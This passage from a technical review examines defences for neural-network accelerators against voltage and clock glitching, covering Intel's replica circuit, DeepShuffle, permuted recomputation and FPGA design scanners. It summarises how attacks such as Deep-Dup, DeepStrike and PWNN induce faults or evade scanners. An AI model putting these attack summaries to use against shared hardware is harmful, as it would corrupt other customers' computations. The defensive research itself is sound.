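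The regulator also offers little protection on a shared FPGA. An attacker's circuit draws current from the same side of the regulator as the victim's, so the voltage drop can reach the victim without passing through the regulator. Even a very good filter at the input does not block this kind of attack, so sensors near the logic have to detect it.

### Intel's tunable replica circuit

Intel has used a delay sensor to detect glitches in mass-produced processors since its 12th-generation Core chips. The company first developed the circuit to deal with ageing chips, according to *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (Nemiroff and Tokunaga, 2022). A flip-flop sends a signal down an adjustable delay chain, and a second flip-flop checks whether it has arrived by the next clock edge. The circuit outputs a single bit for on time or late, so it raises an alarm but does not measure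 how far the voltage has fallen.

Intel chose the replica circuit over analogue voltage detectors because it is small, easy to transfer to new manufacturing processes, and sensitive to several kinds of attack. Intel says it is designed to detect glitches on the clock and voltage pins as well as electromagnetic pulses. Analogue detectors are more precise and can monitor voltage and clock separately. The replica circuit does not react if the voltage and the clock frequency both rise, because the signal travels faster but has less time to arrive. This may matter little in practice, since the protected circuits speed up as well.

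Every chip needs its own setting because transistors differ slightly from one chip to the next. Intel chooses one alarm voltage for the whole product. During manufacturing, test equipment measures each chip's delay at normal voltage, calculates the delay expected at the alarm voltage, and stores the setting permanently in the chip.

The first version missed some glitches because the alarm voltage was too low. Raising the delay setting on a test chip from 84 to 92 widened the range of glitches the circuit caught, but raising it further to 96 brought no useful improvement. Intel then changed the alarm voltage and calibrated a new batch of chips. According to Nemiroff and Tokunaga, these chips detected attacks at every glitch length tested and raised no false alarms. Intel also hired Riscure, a security testing company, to attack the chips with clock glitches, voltage glitches and electromagnetic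 pulses. Some glitches caused faults, but the countermeasures detected all of them.

These results are encouraging, particularly because the first failure led to a correction before mass production. But the presentation does not include the number of attempts, so the miss and false-alarm rates are unknown.

The circuit monitors the supply and clock of a small, separate security processor that checks the rest of the system. An alarm resets only that processor, so the circuit does not protect a neural network. It instead defends against attacks like those on the Nvidia Tegra X2 and Tesla's security processor, in which the attacker takes control before the network starts. To protect an accelerator, a designer would need similar circuits near its multipliers and a response to alarms that suits inference.

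Delay sensors can miss some faults because they are also made of logic gates and flip-flops. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, Askeland, Nikova and Nikov tested three similar detectors on an FPGA, one of them equivalent to Intel's. They used specially shaped clock glitches, too fast for the detectors to register, to cause faults in an encryption circuit. None of the four attacks worked against all three detectors, and a combination of two of the designs would have stopped every attack. Askeland and colleagues do not expect the attacks to be directly reproducible with voltage glitches, which are harder to control so finely, and think they are unlikely to work on Intel's much faster chips.

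### What happens after the alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the accelerator's clock, which can prevent later errors, but even a fast sensor may raise the alarm after some errors have occurred. Xie and colleagues' accelerator starts a new step every 2 ns, while a 200 MHz sensor produces a reading every 5 ns. Two or three steps may therefore go wrong before the alarm, even if the alarm circuit adds no delay, and stopping the clock does not correct them.

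As with ordinary power-saving, restarting the clock can itself disturb the voltage, so an accelerator that stops after every alarm should restart in stages.

Slowing the clock avoids a complete stop. In the earlier example with a 2.0 ns clock period, a 10% voltage drop increases the slowest path's delay from 1.75 to 2.17 ns. Reducing the clock frequency by about 8% would be enough, as long as the change takes effect before the next late signal. Raising the voltage instead could take too long, as with the 90 ns regulator of Xie and colleagues.

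An alarm that comes too late to prevent an error is still useful if the accelerator can withhold the result. VGG-16 took 181 ms per image on the graphics card used by Rinkinen and colleagues, so a sensor would have ample time to report a glitch before the answer left the chip. The system could then repeat the whole computation, or only the layer that was running when the voltage fell. It should first reload any weights it received during the drop.

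A detector that accumulates alarms loses this advantage. At 30 images a second, 11 inferences take 0.37 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about five metres. By then the system will already have acted on most of the answers, though the alarm can still lead it to reload its weights or switch to a backup.

The overhead of these responses depends on how often alarms occur. Repeating one inference after every alarm adds 36% to the computation if the false-alarm rate is 36%, but only 0.1% if the rate is 0.1%. The limit also has to match the point of first failure, because setting it well above that point causes many correct computations to be repeated, and setting it below lets errors through.

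On a shared FPGA, the provider can also cut off the customer causing the faults by reprogramming that customer's region, without interrupting the others. A short glitch will be over by then, so this protects only later inferences. The provider also has to be sure of the source, because an attacker who could make another customer appear responsible could get that customer shut down.

Any automatic response gives an attacker a way to interrupt the service. Resetting a security processor after each glitch is reasonable, because a delayed start is better than a compromised one. However, a robot or vehicle that loses its vision system after each glitch may be less safe than one that continues with occasional errors. MITRE, a US research organisation that publishes security guidance for embedded devices, notes that combining hardware and software measures can work better than using any single one.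 In an accelerator, a sensor could trigger a more computationally demanding check, such as a checksum, to show whether the voltage drop had changed a result.

### How the same sensors help attackers

An attacker with a circuit on the same FPGA can also build a delay sensor. Because the attacker's circuit shares a power supply with the victim's accelerator, the sensor records the voltage changes that the accelerator causes. Layers of different types and sizes draw current in different patterns, so the recording shows when each layer starts and ends. The DeepStrike attacker used such a sensor to aim glitches at a particular layer.

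Voltage recordings can reveal more than timing. In *Side-Channel Awareness in Neural Network FPGA Accelerators*, a summary of his doctoral research, Meyers reports that they identified the type of network with 100% accuracy across several devices and temperatures. In other experiments, he used them to recover images or sounds that the network was processing, and up to 96% of these were recognisable. If the victim uses a publicly available model, an attacker who knows its type could find a copy and use it to compute the gradients needed to choose damaging faults.

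The attacker can often gather more evidence than the defender. A network repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for every input, so the attacker can average many recordings to reduce the noise. Spielmann and colleagues collected 1.8 million recordings for each encryption key on a data-centre card. The defender may have only one chance to detect a glitch, although a glitch produces a much larger signal than normal activity.

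Banning sensors from customers' designs would be difficult. Automatic checks can find the loops in ring oscillators, but a routing delay sensor consists mainly of ordinary wires and flip-flops. A strict ban would also prevent customers from monitoring their own supply voltage. At the least, the provider should keep the readings of its own sensors private, so that an attacker cannot get the same information without building a sensor.

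Training can reduce how much sensor readings reveal about a network's inputs. Meyers reports that training a network to leak less information through its power use made attempts to reconstruct its inputs about 66% less successful. The same training may make faults harder to detect from power activity, because that detection also relies on the link between a network's values and the current it draws.

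## Trials against attackers who search or adapt

Most of the coverage figures so far are averages over faults chosen without regard to the defence. If a check detects 99% of all possible faults, an attacker who can keep trying random faults needs about 100 attempts to find one that gets past it. If the accelerator runs the same way every time, that fault will then work every time. The attacker can also choose the most damaging of the faults that get past. *BARE-AI* (2026) assumes an attacker of this kind, who searches for a network's most sensitive weight bits, and lists voltage glitching among the ways to flip them.

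A defender can make the search less useful by varying the computation between runs, for example by changing the start time of a duplicated run, so that a fault that worked once will probably fail the next time. On a shared FPGA, the provider can also refuse to load circuits that could cause a voltage drop. Both approaches need testing against an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and adjusts the attack to suit, but few defences against voltage faults have been tested this way.

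### Shuffling the weight transfers

Deep-Dup, Rakin and colleagues' attack on weight transfers, finds its targets by trial and error. This works because an accelerator normally loads its weights in the same order for every inference. Luo and colleagues designed DeepShuffle (2024) to change that order each time.

The new order does not change the answer as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. A convolutional layer produces several maps of values, called channels. The next layer multiplies each channel by that channel's weights and adds up the products. Suppose two channels have the values 3 and 5, and the next layer's weights for them are 2 and 1. The sum is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. If the accelerator computes the channels in the opposite order and swaps the weights to match, the sum is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 11. But the weights now reach the chip in a different order, so a glitch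 at a given moment hits a different weight.

DeepShuffle leaves the inputs of the first layer in place because a colour image has only three channels, which allow just six orders. It also leaves the outputs of the last layer in place because each one represents a class. The channels in between can still be shuffled in many ways, since 64 channels have about 10⁸⁹ possible orders. The software changes only the pointers the accelerator uses to find each weight, so DeepShuffle needs no retraining or new hardware.

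Luo and colleagues built a shared-FPGA prototype on a ZCU104 board and tested five image classifiers. In each round, the attacker tries several glitches and adds the most damaging one to the attack. The table shows the accuracy remaining after the attack succeeded or reached the limit of 1,000 rounds.

| Network and data | No attack | Attack without DeepShuffle | Attack with DeepShuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
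| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.13% | 11.98% after 241 rounds | 72.8% after 1,000 rounds |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.79% | 11.8% after 68 rounds | 11.8% after 456 rounds |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.5% | 0.22% after 213 rounds | 6.84% after 1,000 rounds |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.78% | 0.52% after 374 rounds | 60.7% after 1,000 rounds |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet | 71.13% | 0.13% after 2 rounds | 1.88% after 20 rounds |

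VGG-11 and ResNet-50 remained usable, while the two compact networks, ResNet-20 and MobileNet-V2, still failed. Luo and colleagues count ResNet-18 as a success because its accuracy stayed above the undefended level, but at 6.84% it is of little use. In a separate experiment with 20 trials, ResNet-18 still averaged about 35% accuracy after 400 rounds, and the protection seemed to have levelled off. The result after 1,000 rounds suggests that it had not, so a shorter test would have made the defence look better than it is.

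DeepShuffle therefore mainly delays the attack. The 1,000 rounds against ResNet-18 required 1.28 million inferences. At this accelerator's speed of half a second per image, that is about a week of continuous running, compared with a day and a half for the 213 rounds without the defence. The attack on MobileNet-V2 required only 25,600 inferences, which would take less than four hours even at ResNet-18's speed. With DeepShuffle, the attack needed about seven times as many rounds (351 instead of 49) to reduce a network that recognises spoken commands to guessing.

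DeepShuffle worked better against attackers who wanted a specific result than against those trying to lower overall accuracy. In one test, the attacker tried to make the networks misclassify images of ships. Without DeepShuffle, accuracy on ships fell below 2% for both VGG-11 and ResNet-20. With it, VGG-11 still recognised 95% of ships after 1,000 rounds and ResNet-20 about 70%. This is probably because an attack on one class has to hit particular weights, whereas many different faults will lower overall accuracy.

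### Adaptive tests of DeepShuffle

Luo and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about the shuffling and tests more candidates in each round. For ResNet-20, a hundredfold increase in effort per round reduced the number of rounds from 456 to 106 but raised the total number of inferences from 1.17 million to 27.1 million. The attack that used the fewest inferences took about 164,000 without DeepShuffle and 1.17 million with it, about seven times as many.

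Less frequent shuffling weakened the protection. At one fixed level of effort, the attack on ResNet-20 took 193 rounds when the order changed at every inference, 93 when it changed at every second inference, 73 when it changed at every fifth, and 16 without shuffling.

These tests leave out a more obvious adaptation, which is to target a single layer. DeepShuffle changes the order of weights within a layer but still runs the layers in sequence, so an attacker can choose which layer to hit, if not which weight. When Luo and colleagues attacked ResNet-20 one layer at a time, most of the later layers kept accuracy at 60% or more after 400 rounds, but attacking the first layer cut accuracy to little more than 20%. They argue that an attacker without knowledge of the network could not aim accurately at one layer. However, the *DeepStrike* attacker did so with a delay sensor, although those glitches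 hit the arithmetic and not the weight transfers.

Running the sensitive layers where the attack cannot affect them would help. The accelerator in these experiments normally runs the first convolutional layer and the final layer on the board's ordinary processor, and Luo and colleagues say this partly explains its resistance to Deep-Dup.

The DeepShuffle team also excludes an attacker who causes more faults, on the grounds that this would be easier to notice. But DeepShuffle raises no alarm, so noticing the attack would require a sensor or a check on the results. The paper's reviewers were also concerned that the defence becomes less effective as the attack grows stronger, and the team agreed.

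Generating the new orders added between 2.42% (ResNet-18) and 2.83% (ResNet-101) to the inference time. The paper gives the overhead in one sentence as about 2.5 times the inference time, but its measurements show that this should be 2.5%. The percentage is low partly because the accelerator is slow. Shuffling took 12.1 milliseconds for ResNet-18, which would add 24% on an accelerator ten times as fast, unless the processor prepared each order in advance.

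### Permuting and rechecking the final layer

DeepShuffle protects weights in transit but does not detect a wrong sum. Ordoñez and Yang (2024), in *Enhancing DNN Accelerator Integrity via Selective and Permuted Recomputation*, protect the sums in a network's final layer, which produces one score per class. They had earlier shown that a brief glitch during this layer could push the answer towards classes the attacker chose. The accelerator computed the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a fixed order, up to 16 at a time, so the timing of the glitch determined which classes received false scores.

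The defence first changes the order in which the accelerator processes the classes. It divides them into 63 groups of up to 16, starts with a random group and moves ahead by a fixed step, continuing the count from the beginning when it passes the end. With eight groups numbered 0 to 7, for example, a start at 6 and a step of 5 give the order 6, 3, 0, 5, 2, 7, 4, 1. The step and the number of groups must have no common factor greater than 1, or the accelerator would skip some groups.

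It then rechecks suspiciously high scores. The highest score determines the answer, so a false score usually changes the answer only if it is large and positive. If any score in a group reaches a set threshold (112 out of a possible 127 for ResNet-50), the accelerator recomputes that group at a random later point in the layer. If the two results differ, it keeps the one closer to zero.

Ordoñez and Yang tested three image classifiers on an AMD KV260 FPGA board, using clock glitches instead of voltage drops. Permutation alone reduced the attack's success rate from 67–90% to 1.1–1.3%. This is close to the 1.6% expected by chance, which is the probability that a random group of 16 contains a given class.

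The next table shows the results for the full defence. Critical faults are those that change the network's answer.

| Network | Critical faults detected | Accuracy without faults | One fault, no defence | One fault, with defence | Two faults, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 93.3% | 77.7% | 11.2% | 74.1% | 73.1% |
| InceptionV3 | 90.3% | 92.0% | 19.1% | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| MobileNetV3 | 91.3% | 78.6% | 30.4% | 71.2% | 70.7% |

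The check flagged only 41% to 77% of faulty groups, but it is designed to ignore faults that leave the answer unchanged. Computing a flagged group a third time and taking the middle value raised accuracy by at most about two percentage points, so most of the remaining loss came from faults the check missed.

Rechecking added 1.45% to 1.61% to the computation in the final layer, or about one group in 63. Some rechecking is unavoidable even without an attack, because the correct class often scores high enough to trigger it. Duplicating the whole layer would add 100%. However, the final layer of ResNet-50 performs only about 2 million of the network's roughly 4 billion multiplications, so even duplicating it would add very little to the network's total arithmetic. The saving would matter more if designers could extend the method to larger layers.

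### Gaps in the recomputation scheme

Ordoñez and Yang designed the scheme to resist an informed attacker. The random delay makes it hard to corrupt both computations with one long glitch or a well-timed second glitch. But they tested the scheme with only one or two faults per run, and not against an attacker who adapts to it. They also assumed that the attacker will not glitch the whole layer, which excludes steady undervolting.

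An adaptive test would probably expose weaknesses in the published procedure. The accelerator must recompute a suspicious group before the layer ends, so a group near the end has few possible time slots, and the last group has none. The procedure also stores only one group at a time, so a second suspicious group can replace the first before the accelerator has rechecked it.

The rule for choosing between two results can also fail. If the first computation correctly gives 118 and a glitch turns the second into 20, the rule keeps 20, and the network may choose the wrong class. Computing the group a third time would correct this error if the third result was right.

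The clock glitches may also have been an easier test than a voltage drop, because they affected the clock of the accelerator's computing units while the defence ran as software on the board's processor. A drop on a shared supply could disturb both the multipliers and the checking logic. Like other forms of recomputation, the scheme also misses corrupted weights in the on-chip buffer.

### Screening customers' designs

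On a shared FPGA, the provider can try to keep the attacker's circuit off the chip. Customers submit a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. The provider's software turns it into a bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA, and can inspect the design in either form.

Amazon's cloud service rejects ring oscillators and some similar loops, but the attacks on shared FPGAs used circuits designed to pass such checks. *On the Security Challenges and Risks of Multi-Tenant FPGAs in the Cloud* (2020) notes that inspection also conflicts with customers' wish to keep their designs secret. A provider cannot inspect a properly encrypted bitstream because it looks like random data.

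Researchers have built more thorough scanners, and others have repeatedly evaded them. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) describes an early FPGA "antivirus" that searched for known malicious circuit patterns. New variants evaded it, and an updated version then detected every malicious circuit known at the time. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) describes later methods that reconstruct the netlist from the bitstream or use machine learning to recognise suspicious bitstreams directly.

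Attackers moved on to circuits built from ordinary components, such as encryption modules, and hid power-wasting circuits inside useful designs. In *MaliGNNoma*, Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues (2024) compared five earlier scanners. One could find hidden circuits and another could find attacks built from ordinary components, but none could do both. Their own scanner, which uses a neural network that takes the netlist as a graph, classified 98.24% of designs correctly and can point to the part of the circuit that triggered an alarm. The team confirmed on a real FPGA that the malicious designs in the test caused faults in neighbouring regions. They present the scanner as a first layer of protection, to be combined with isolation between customers and monitoring at run time.

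*Meta-Scanner* (Nassar, Krautter and colleagues) uses information that the provider's software produces while generating the bitstream, such as the estimated power consumption and how often parts of the design repeat. Neither measure is enough alone, because the power estimate is very inaccurate for some malicious circuits and a nearly empty design also looks repetitive. A classifier combining five such measures was right for 97.9% of 475 designs, compared with at most 84.0% for earlier scanners.

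The classifier sorts designs into three levels of risk. The provider rejects high-risk designs, accepts low-risk ones, and allows at most one medium-risk design on each FPGA. This limit makes it possible to react in time. Sensors need about 10 to 21 microseconds to locate an attacker, and some attacks succeed sooner. One existing method can disconnect a region in about 1.5 microseconds, but only if the provider has chosen the region in advance, which is easy when the chip holds only one medium-risk design.

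These accuracy figures are for attacks that the researchers already knew how to build. In *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026) trained a scanner to detect a broader class of malicious circuits. They leave to future work any bitstreams deliberately disguised to fool it. In a test, the scanner caught 127 malicious designs and missed 7, or about 5%. If each new variant of a malicious design had an independent 5% chance of acceptance, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting one through after 13 submissions. A provider should therefore treat repeated rejections as a warning that the customer may be an attacker.

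### Neural networks as power-wasting circuits

*PWNN* (Xu, Meschkov and colleagues, 2026) presents a more basic challenge to screening. The team at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology used AMD's open-source tools to build accelerators for binary neural networks. The accelerators behave normally on ordinary inputs, but with specially trained weights and certain inputs, so many signals switch at once that the supply voltage drops.

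The designs passed the vendor's checks because the circuit itself is ordinary. The harmful behaviour depends on the weights and inputs, which the customer can change after the provider has loaded the design. The same circuit can therefore do useful work while someone is monitoring it, and estimating its worst-case power in advance is impractical.

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two boards, with 500,000 encryptions on each. It caused errors in 19.5% of encryptions on the small PYNQ-Z2 and 56.6% on the larger ZCU104 in the configuration they highlight. On both boards, the errors could be used to recover the encryption key. The attack also caused errors in a simple adder.

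None of the victims was a neural network, so these results do not show how much accuracy an accelerator would lose. An encryption circuit is a more fragile target because a single wrong bit can help reveal the key, whereas a classifier may still be right despite many small errors, as the one on the Stratix 10 was.

Xu and colleagues predict, without testing it, that machine-learning scanners would also struggle to recognise their designs, because an attacker can vary the network's size and structure each time. A scanner that flagged every binary network would catch these designs, but it would also reject legitimate customers' binary networks.

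They recommend monitoring the voltage while the designs run and detecting errors in the victim's circuit. The culprit could still be hard to find because the attack is brief. The rule proposed by Nassar and colleagues might help if the provider treated every neural network accelerator as a medium-risk design. Each FPGA could then host only one such accelerator, so two customers with neural networks could no longer share an FPGA.
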